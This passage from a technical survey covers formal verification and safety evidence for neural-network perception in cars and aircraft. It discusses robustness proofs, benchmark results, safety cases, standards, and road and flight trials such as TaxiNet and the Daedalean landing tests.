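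A proof certificate can confirm a verifier's verdict on a new network, whereas tests with known answers can only reveal that the verifier makes mistakes. In the two-ReLU example from the first section, one case had y = 2x − 1 with x at most 1, and the verifier had to rule out y > 1.5. The certificate for this case is the number 2, because multiplying x ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x ≤ 2, so y ≤ 1. A full certificate lists all the cases with the multipliers for each. A short, separate program can check them with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found them or whether its code contains bugs. But the certificate grows with the number of cases, which can be enormous.

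A proof checker has to be more trustworthy than the verifier it checks. The annual software verification competition penalises verdicts without a valid proof, but it checks the proofs with other software verifiers. Manino and colleagues instead compared verdicts with answers they already knew, because the competition's checkers might also be wrong about neural network code.

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in slope limits, describes how Tobler and colleagues did this for a robustness certifier in Dafny, a programming language that supports proofs about code. In the process, they found exploitable flaws in the reference code for an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even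 larger share.

The survey also identifies a design weakness in several such methods. They estimate the slope limit by approaching the true value from below, so stopping early makes the network look safer than it is. With a margin of 1 and a true limit of 2, the safe radius is 0.5, but an estimate of 1.6 would give 0.625. Other procedures avoid this error by approaching the true value from above.

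Murray found false certificates issued even by the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its proof wrongly assumes that the network does too. A proof certificate has the same gap unless the constraints it refers to describe the rounded arithmetic of the deployed program.

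## Road vehicles: camera perception and the evidence accepted for it

Nobody knows how to state mathematically the property that matters most for a car's camera network. A collision-avoidance network receives a distance, two angles and two speeds, so an engineer can describe "an intruder close ahead" with a few inequalities. A camera network receives the brightness of thousands or millions of pixels, and no practical list of inequalities on those values describes a pedestrian.

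In *CAMUS* (2020), Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues would like to prove that, for any image that contains pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, the car detects and avoids all of them. The input set X would then have to be the set of all such images. Defining that set would require a program that could decide, for every image, whether it contains pedestrians and where they are. Such a program would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the car would not need the network. Using every possible image as X does not help either, because almost all combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise, for which there is no right answer.

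Listing dangerous scenes by hand also leaves gaps. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash after which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A test designer could easily overlook that combination.

### What a pixel bound covers

Most proofs about images are therefore limited to local robustness around one photograph. As with the Boeing photographs, even a small radius covers an enormous number of images. But if each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 1, a person would see them all as the same photograph.

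Ordinary events on the road change pixels by far more. The brightness values below are illustrative:

| Event | Brightness before | Brightness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog replaces a fifth of the light from a dark coat with grey light of brightness 220 | 40 | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 220 = 76 | 36 |
| A grey post hides part of a white sign | 230 | 90 | 140 |
| A pedestrian in a dark coat steps in front of a bright wall | 200 | 40 | 160 |
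| The camera shifts by one pixel at the edge of the coat | 40 | 200 | 160 |

A proof with a radius of 15 covers none of these images. The limit applies to every pixel, so one pixel outside it is enough to exclude an image.

A larger radius does not solve the problem, because long before it is large enough to include fog or a new object, it can include images for which the original answer is wrong. At a radius of 80, for example, the dark coat can brighten from 40 to 120 while the wall behind it darkens from 200 to 120, leaving a uniform grey in which no detector could be expected to find the pedestrian.

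Engineers can instead describe a physical change with a formula and prove robustness to that change. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition concerns indoor robots whose camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give example limits of 0.00025 degrees and a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels in less than a millionth of a second. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

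### Traffic signs and object detectors

The same competition includes three sets of problems on road signs or object detection. The table shows the best tool's result on each:

| Problem set | Networks | What may change | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Three, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Every pixel, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
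| Object detector (YOLO) | One, reading images of 52 by 52 pixels | Pixels, within a fixed limit | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign detectors (CCTSDB-YOLO) | Two, with about 100,000 parameters | Two input numbers | 11 | 28 | 0 |

The traffic-sign classifiers are binary networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The most accurate one labels 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any robustness property for any of the three. The 45 problems come from nine photographs, each tested at five radii. Counterexamples exist for 36 of them, so at least eight of the nine photographs have one within 15 brightness levels.

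YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of detectors that find and label all the objects in an image in one pass. The competition version replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, trained to resist small changes. It divides the image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in all. The property holds if the network still detects the original object with enough confidence in at least one box.

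That requirement is modest because, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, it does not rule out extra boxes around objects that do not exist. It also applies to the raw output, before the usual step that removes overlapping boxes, so the proof would still hold if that step made a mistake. A car brakes in response to the final list of objects, and braking for a phantom pedestrian on a fast road is dangerous too. Ladner and colleagues do not report that any of these networks runs in a production car, so all of them count as studied.

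### Defining a pedestrian with a simulator

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to define the image set through a simulator. Let s be a list of settings, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians, and let g(s) be the image that the simulator draws from them. The perception network p looks at the image and tries to recover the settings. The property is

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every possible s,

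which means that the recovered settings are never further than ε from the true ones. A pedestrian is now whatever the simulator draws when the settings call for one. Engineers can leave out settings that do not matter, such as decoration, and verify the part of the software that chooses the car's response separately. A change in traffic rules would then not require a new proof about perception.

The experiment used tiny black-and-white images drawn by a simulator, in which each obstacle was one white pixel. The network had to order a change of direction if an obstacle lay in the bottom half of the image. The fastest of four solvers took 0.04 seconds to prove that the network never missed an obstacle in images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. None of the other three finished the largest case within an hour. The simulator could generate 19,650 different images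 at that size, few enough for a computer to test them all.

For a real car, the verifier would need a mathematical description of a simulator with thousands or millions of settings. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that for future work. Even then, the proof would have the same weakness as Zakrzewski's proof for the fuel gauge. If the simulator draws fog or clothing incorrectly, the proof covers the wrong images.

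Another benchmark in the 2026 competition replaces the simulator with a trained image generator. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and draws a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. With only five inputs, the problem is small enough for current tools, even though the eight combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

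A counterexample may be the fault of either the perception network or the image generator, which may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include an overturned lorry or a person in a wheelchair.

### Starting the proof inside the network

Audi, the Bavarian research institute fortiss and the car-parts supplier Denso took a different approach to verifying an industrial network. Audi had developed the network to suggest, from a camera image, the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. It served as a hot standby, running alongside the main system and ready to take over. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to show, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends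 to the right. They do not state its exact size, but note that such networks can have millions of neurons.

Their method skips the pixels and begins at a layer close to the output:

1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right. A small classifier then learns to answer that question from the values in the chosen layer.
2. A program records the lowest and highest value that each node in the layer takes on the training images. If one node's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, that becomes its permitted range.
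3. A verifier looks for any combination of permitted values that makes the classifier answer "bends right" and makes the remaining layers suggest steering far left.
4. While the car drives, a run-time monitor checks whether the values stay within their ranges and gives a warning if they do not.

The third step checks only the last few layers, which are small enough for mixed-integer programming. If no permitted combination of values causes the unwanted output, no image that produces permitted values can cause it, however complicated the earlier layers are.

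Calculating the ranges from the pixels instead would have needed no assumption about the training data, but an input set that allows every pixel any brightness always led to counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. Because separate ranges for each node were often too loose as well, Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring nodes, which excludes unrealistic combinations much as Liu's convex hull does for aircraft data.

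They proved the property about steering far left, provided the values stay within the recorded ranges. They could not prove the stricter property that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the method failed at the first step because the classifier did little better than chance. A network that only has to suggest a path tends to discard other information before its last layers, so the classifier lacks the information it needs.

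The proof assumes that every value stays within its range and that the classifier makes no mistake, but the monitor checks only the first assumption. If the road bends right and the classifier misses the bend, the proof does not apply to that image, even if every value is within its range and no warning appears.

Cheng and colleagues allow for such mistakes with a probability γ, the share of all images in which the road bends right but the classifier misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the training images the classifier missed. Because γ is a share of all images, it can be much smaller than the share of right-hand bends the classifier misses. If 50 of 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 5, γ is 0.005 and the guarantee holds for 99.5% of images, but the proof leaves out 10% of right-hand bends.

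The training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway and covered different weather conditions and lanes. The paper calls its evaluation preliminary and does not report that the network reached a production car or that an authority assessed the proof.

### A toolkit that engineers used mostly for testing

The software behind this work grew out of an open-source toolkit described in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). The toolkit combines formal verification with run-time monitoring and several measures of data and test quality. Audi used a proprietary version on a level-3 component for motorway manoeuvres. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. The paper says the toolkit helped improve the component, but it does not report a proof of any property of the component or say whether the component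 went on sale.

The paper's own verification example is a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Two other programs find the vehicles and the lane in the camera image, and the network receives up to ten vehicle boxes. If there are only eight vehicles, boxes nine and ten are empty, and the network should never choose either. Because the network's input is boxes instead of pixels, engineers can write this property exactly. The paper shows the command that starts the verifier but not the network's size or the verdict. An earlier study from fortiss, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), uses a similar property for a motorway motion predictor, which should never suggest moving right when another vehicle is there.

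The toolkit directly tests some conditions, such as fog, that pixel-bounded proofs leave out. In one example, the toolkit added artificial weather and noise to images of German traffic signs. Haze and fog barely changed the network's confidence, while snow had a larger effect. Random noise reduced its confidence in one "end of no overtaking" sign from 100% to 16.6%. These results apply only to the images that the toolkit produced.

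The toolkit also measures how varied a data set is. Three kinds of weather, day or night, two lanes, three road shapes and a wet or dry surface give 72 combinations. Six photographs cover at most 8% of these. They can cover a larger share of the pairs of conditions, such as "rain and night", and in the example they covered 32 of 57. The toolkit then suggests which scene to photograph next. Covering every pair is a realistic goal, but a data set that does so can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

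Later users found the formal part hard to apply. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two projects, one on retinal images and one on cameras in road tunnels. Neither team used formal verification, because they did not understand the networks' internal features well enough to write the properties. The tunnel system used the detector YOLOv3 to find pedestrians and stationary vehicles, and it outperformed the older system in a working tunnel. The tunnel team ran the noise tests, which cut the network's confidence by 95% on average, and retrained the network to make it more robust to noise. Human operators also checked the system's reports.

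### Cruise control without a camera

Engineers can again write useful properties when a network receives distances and speeds, but they can still write them badly. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained three small networks to imitate an adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars. Each network receives the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and suggests an acceleration. Production cars use ordinary control laws for this function, so the networks were only a study.

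Demarchi and colleagues used their own verifier, NeVer2, to check three properties. The acceleration should stay between −3 and 1 metres per second squared, the car should not speed up when it is too close, and it should not brake when it is far away. They checked the last two properties with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 20 metres. For one pair of settings (a time gap of 1.5 seconds and an extra margin of 5 metres), the results were as follows:

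| Hidden nodes | Acceleration within limits | No speeding up when close | No braking when far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Proved | Violated with both tolerances | Proved only with 20 m |
| 70 | Proved | Proved only with 20 m | Violated with both tolerances |
| 90 | Proved | Violated with both tolerances | Violated with both tolerances |

Every check took less than a minute. NeVer2 found the violations in its complete setting, which computes the network's exact range of outputs, so loose bounds do not explain them. Without a tolerance, small training errors can violate the two distance properties, because the suggested acceleration must be exactly zero at the boundary between "too close" and "far away", and a trained network rarely matches a value exactly.

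The condition for "too close" also looks wrong. Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance as the time gap multiplied by the car's own speed, plus the margin. At 30 metres per second this is 1.5 × 30 + 5 = 50 metres. But the property in the paper uses the relative speed r of the car ahead:

1.5 × r + 5 ≥ D + ε,

where D is the distance and ε the tolerance. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, r is 0, and with no tolerance the condition applies only when they are at most 5 metres apart. With a tolerance of 20 metres, it can apply only if the car ahead is at least 10 metres per second faster. This may be a misprint. If NeVer2 checked the condition as printed, the one successful proof about speeding up does not cover a slower car ahead, which is the main reason to have the system.

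The 2026 competition added 50 cruise-control problems, and its results show how close such properties can come to being violated. One tool proved 34 of them, and two others each found counterexamples to 17. Those numbers add up to 51, so at least one property has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. This can happen because the rules give full points to a counterexample that misses the violation by up to 0.0001, but do not count it against a tool that reports a proof.

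### A safety case that rests on tests

Developers of safety-critical systems often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that uses a YOLO detector to find pedestrians and then brakes. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in an industry-grade simulator, not in a car. Its software and safety case are both public.

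Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model and its integration into the whole system, and together produce 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS allows either tests or formal verification at the verification stage. The team chose tests because these are much more mature for networks like SMIRK's, so the evidence for the network includes no formal proof.

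A local-robustness proof would have added only one item to the verification stage. The other stages would still have needed evidence that the requirements were right and that the images represented the ODD. The team also tested the complete braking system in the simulator, because testing the detector on individual images can miss failures that appear only when the system runs. SMIRK also checks for images unlike its training data.

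Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as they could, but the safety case was still large. They also warn that a simulator includes only a limited range of objects that are not pedestrians. Real streets contain statues, posters and reflections, which are missing from simulated training data unless somebody chose to model them.

### What standards and approval rules ask for

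ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, covers hazards caused by faults. It requires evidence that each safety-related component meets its safety goals, and *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) applies that requirement to neural networks. The standard recommends formal verification as one of several ways to check conventional software at its higher integrity levels, but does not require it.

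A camera-based neural network can miss a pedestrian if its training did not prepare it for the scene, even when the hardware and code have no faults. ISO 21448 addresses such hazards, and Borg and colleagues describe its process based on a 2022 draft. Developers identify scenes that could cause dangerous behaviour, test the system in the ones they know about, and then search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use and repeat the process. They need evidence that dangerous unknown scenes are rare enough, but do not have to prove that none exist.

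ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. Proofs that a perception system tolerates any pixel changes within a small bound are therefore less useful as evidence under this standard, because they are designed for the worst combination of changes, which an attacker might construct but weather and traffic rarely produce. They are still relevant to sensor noise.

Newer documents focus more directly on AI and automated driving:

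- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** extends the two ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. It asks for a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system meets its safety requirements.
- **UL 4600**, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer.
- **UN Regulation 157** covers automated lane keeping. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads.
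- **The newer UN rules on automated driving systems** cover a wider range of driving. They combine a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring after the vehicle enters service.

Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at no more than 5 kilometres per hour, which resembles a closed-loop property. Testers check this with a dummy on a track, so the evidence covers only the speeds and positions they tried, in that day's weather. A proof could in principle cover all speeds and positions, but it would need a mathematical description of how the pedestrian looks to the camera.

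None of these standards and rules requires a proof about a neural network for approval. Manufacturers may submit one, and some may have done so without public record, since they rarely publish their approval files. None of the automotive studies described here reports that an authority accepted such a proof as evidence.

### Evidence from cars in service

Waymo's driverless taxis are fully in service, giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. The public evidence for their safety is statistical. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

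Evidence from road driving covers much that the proofs leave out: real cameras and other sensors, rain, roadworks, unpredictable people, and all the software that acts on what the sensors detect. It can also be collected without a formal definition of a pedestrian. But it is an average over the places, weather and software versions in which the cars drove, so a rare and dangerous situation may barely affect it. It is also available only after the cars have been driven, whereas a proof can be completed before the first trip.

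On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the events would not have added to its count of injury crashes. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

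California acted on the cars' behaviour on the road, despite the favourable average. A proof that small pixel changes do not alter a detector's output would not have ruled out this behaviour. To prove that a car never enters a closed freeway, engineers would first have to define a closure in terms of what the car's sensors receive. That definition would have to cover closures marked by cones, signs, parked patrol cars or an officer waving traffic away.

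## Trials on real vehicles with cameras and lidar

To prove something about a vehicle that steers by camera or lidar (which measures distances with laser beams), engineers need a mathematical description of what the sensor will receive. Researchers have calculated this description from geometry, learned it from images, or replaced it with measured error rates. Only a test with a real sensor can show whether the description is accurate. In the cases below, researchers ran such tests on a model race car and a landing-guidance system, but the published analyses of Boeing's taxiing network relied mainly on a simulator.

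### A race car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified steering networks for a one-tenth-scale race car and then drove the car. The track is a square of hallways. Ten times a second, a network turns lidar distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. Constant throttle gives the car a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 nodes each and learned to steer by trial and error in simulation.

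The lidar model calculates each reading from the car's position and heading. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is

d / cos φ,

up to a maximum range of 5 metres. A wall 1 metre away gives a reading of 1 metre at 0 degrees and 3.86 metres at 75 degrees. Turning the car by one degree barely changes the first reading but changes the second by about a quarter of a metre, so rays that run almost parallel to a wall quickly loosen the verifier's bounds. Near a corner, a ray could hit any of several walls, and the verifier must follow each possibility separately.

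The closed-loop safety property covers 7 seconds, long enough for the car to take one turn. The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway and must never come within 0.3 metres of a wall. The verifier, Verisig, converts the network into equations of the same kind as those for the car's motion and computes every position the car could reach. To keep the bounds tight, the team cut the starting strip into slices of 0.5 centimetres, or 0.2 where that failed, and verified each separately.

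A full scan from this lidar has 1,081 rays, far more than Verisig could handle. With 21 rays, Verisig proved the property for seven of twelve networks. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 slices for one network, and with 61 it finished none. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and most of the rest went to the car and lidar models.

### Which assumption failed

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve 21-ray networks on a car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They did ten runs with each network with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered, for a total of 240. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof.

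| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two proved with 0.2 cm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five proved with 0.5 cm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Five not proved | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

One of the proved networks crashed in all ten runs with the reflective surfaces uncovered. The proof assumed that every ray returns the distance to the first wall in its path. A reflective surface can deflect the ray, and the lidar then detects nothing there. Several missing rays look like an opening in the wall. Lidar faults also caused the crashes with the surfaces covered, because the team could not eliminate every reflection.

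To check this explanation, the team removed five rays around the corner in the simulation. Four of the networks then safely completed 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of their simulated runs. In the real uncovered hallway, the same four had safely completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs. The team tried to train a network that could handle missing rays but failed.

The five networks that were easiest to verify did well even with faulty readings. Ease of verification could be a sign of robustness, but the training algorithm all five shared could explain the result equally well. A sixth network trained with that algorithm also completed nine of ten uncovered runs, even though the verification software crashed on it.

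In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) added the faulty rays to the model. They trained a classifier on the recorded lidar readings to predict which rays will fail at a given position, and the model sets those rays to the maximum range. They also gave the car a component that corrects such readings before they reach the steering network. Using Verisig, they then proved that the car drives safely despite the modelled faults.

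This proof relies on the classifier instead of on perfect reflections, so it does not cover faults in the real hallway that the classifier misses. Waite and colleagues checked the classifier by comparing the steering commands for real and modelled scans, but left the question of how to include its remaining error in the proof to future work. A hallway with different metal surfaces would need new recordings.

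### TaxiNet and the afternoon shadow

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway or taxiway. It uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers.

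In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used falsification, searching for counterexamples by running the whole system in a simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. The simulated aircraft could start up to 8 metres away, so the team gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They varied the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

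The original network met this weaker requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs. Boeing had not told the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps from the failures. Three causes stood out:

- **Dim light.** The system consistently failed in the early morning.
- **An intersection.** Where another runway crossed, it hid the usual markings, and the aircraft veered off the runway.
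- **The aircraft's own shadow.** On clear afternoons, the shadow moved across the picture and performance fluctuated. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

The team also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. All of them now passed, so the network was at fault and not the controller. Retraining on new simulated images helped:

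| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. Shadows and intersections exist at real airports, so these counterexamples are more useful to an engineer than a constructed pattern of pixel changes. But all the pictures came from the flight simulator X-Plane, and the percentages apply only to its simulated light and weather.

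### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, aimed for a proof. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They studied a taxiing network that reads greyscale pictures of only 8 by 16 pixels. It estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and the steering angle is

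φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the left, the formula gives a steering angle of zero when the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the line and parallel to it, so the aircraft settles there. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a bound on the network's errors at every position the aircraft can reach.

The team trained an image generator on 10,000 X-Plane pictures. It produces a picture from p, θ and two more numbers that control other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The team joined the generator and the network under test into one network, as in the competition benchmark on estimating a vehicle's distance. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128. The team then applied Julian and Kochenderfer's cell-by-cell reachability method and proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft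 stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds.

A generator that produces only a narrow range of pictures makes the proof easier but less useful. Katz and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find the closest picture the generator can produce to each training picture. They found that one of their two simplified generators had lost much of the variety in the training data, while the other matched the training pictures closely. Even a small difference matters, because the network could respond differently to a training picture than to the closest generated one.

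The comparison also uses only simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so it provides no evidence about photographs from a real wing camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes such generators as the state of the art for verifying image-based controllers.

### Error rates in place of pictures

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu and colleagues (2023) modeled the network's outputs as probabilities and left pictures out of the model. They divided the aircraft's position and heading into a few bands, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test samples, and counted how often the network chose each possible output for each true band. If 1,000 pictures show the aircraft in the middle band and the network places it too far left in 30, the model assigns that mistake a probability of 0.03. Combined with the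 controller and the aircraft's motion, these probabilities give the chance that the system eventually reaches an unsafe state. The method works for a network of any size because it only needs the network's outputs.

The result is a probability that is only as reliable as the counts used to compute it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much those counts depend on light. For one combination of position and heading, TaxiNet gave the right answer 964 times and one particular wrong answer 44 times in bright conditions. In dark conditions, it gave the right answer 499 times and that same wrong answer 621 times. The paper uses a separate table for each condition because a single table would hide this difference.

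A model that draws a new error at each step from the same table can greatly underestimate the risk when errors persist from one picture to the next. Suppose the network is wrong in 10% of pictures and five wrong answers in a row would take the aircraft off the runway. If the errors are independent, the probability that five given pictures in a row are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the errors come from a shadow that stays in view, the probability could be close to 1 in 10.

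Recent work for the FAA still uses the same kind of simulated data. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system that would align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. They use a small network trained on X-Plane pictures from Stanford. When the network is trained only on morning pictures, its error score (the sum of the mean squared errors of its two outputs) is 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. Training on all conditions reduces the night score to 15.7, still several times the daytime scores of 2.7 to 3.7.

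### Landing guidance in a real aircraft

The Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA tested a camera-based landing system in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes two flights over Florida in a Cessna 182 on 31 March 2021. A pilot flew the aircraft while the system displayed guidance and FAA staff watched. The FAA published the report in May 2022, according to a press release on AVweb (2022).

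The system uses two neural networks, neither of which has a formal proof. The first finds runways in the camera image. The second examines a 128-by-128-pixel section of the image and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and smooths the results over time.

On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite-navigation track most of the way, although that track could itself be off by about 10 metres. The system also worked on several approaches to an airport that was not in its training data. The failures had different causes:

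| Failure | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the runway during sharp manoeuvres | A slow test computer searched for runways only every 1.4 seconds | Found the runway again after a few seconds |
| Could not settle on a runway on two approaches | Several runways in view at the unfamiliar airport | High uncertainty, so no guidance |
| Wrong height and distance | Wrong runway width in the database | Inaccurate distances, correct approach angles |
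| Followed a point outside the runway on two approaches | False detection | Wrong guidance |
| Followed a river with two bridges | It looked like a runway from the air | Brief false detection between airports |

A system can fail even when its networks work correctly, for example if its database gives the wrong runway width. A runway 30 metres wide seen from 1,000 metres away looks the same as one 33 metres wide seen from 1,100 metres, so a 10% error in the recorded width causes a 10% error in the estimated distance and height. The estimated approach angle stays correct.

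The design includes a detector for unfamiliar inputs, meant to withhold guidance when a picture differs too much from the training data. It was unfinished and switched off during the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues later tested it on stored images and report that it easily recognises the false detections that led to wrong guidance. At the threshold they chose, its precision was 98.6% and its recall 96.4%. The unfamiliar images in this test were mostly areas that the first network had wrongly identified as runways, so the figures are weak evidence of how the detector would handle fog or a damaged camera.

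The FAA pilots also reported that the system failed to detect the runway in evening light when they could still see it. During the final landing, the light was poorer than the system was designed for, and the system gave no guidance. The report lists 18 approaches in its summary but plots 20 in its appendix, and either number is far too small to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

### How a statistical guarantee differs from a proof

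Unlike a proof, a statistical guarantee concerns inputs drawn at random from a distribution, such as all the pictures a landing camera will take in service. It typically has the form

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_in is the average error on the samples that engineers collected, and E_out is the average error over the whole distribution. The formula means that if engineers collected many sets of samples in the same way, E_out would exceed E_in by ε or more for at most a fraction δ of those sets. The error on a particular picture can still be large.

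Balduzzi and colleagues calculated an example for the network that estimates the runway's outline. With a million test pictures, they could bound its average error to within about 0.03, in units of the error the network itself predicts. With 10,000 pictures, the margin would be ten times as wide. The team did not have a million pictures or a separate test set, so they used the averages from their validation data (pictures for comparing versions during development) and assumed that a million new pictures would give the same result. They estimated collecting those pictures would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

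The calculation also depends on how the pictures are collected:

- **Independence.** The camera takes six pictures a second, but the team found that errors persist for about three seconds. A million consecutive pictures would therefore provide about as much information as 56,000 independent ones, and the margin would be about four times as wide.
- **Unusual runways.** The team left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. The network also made larger errors on runways it had not seen in training.
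- **Dangerous positions.** When the team divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes, about 300 contained no pictures. Most of these were positions too dangerous to fly for data collection.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) bases its certification argument on the probability of failure. The framework, developed at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, treats the network as a black box. Engineers list the conditions of the operational design domain, such as weather, time of day and runway type, and estimate how often each occurs. A statistical verifier then runs simulations, concentrating on the conditions most likely to cause failure, and weights the results by how common those conditions are. In the paper's example, the system may fail to detect a runway in at most one of 10,000 approaches.

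A network's overall failure rate depends heavily on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a network misses the runway on 0.01% of daytime approaches and 2% of approaches at dusk. If 1% of the test approaches are at dusk, the overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If an operator then flies 20% of its approaches at dusk, the rate rises to about 41 in 10,000, although the network has not changed. Durand and colleagues therefore require test data from the same distribution as the operational design domain (ODD). They also require a separate team to keep the final test set away from the developers, and flight tests to confirm that any simulator is realistic.

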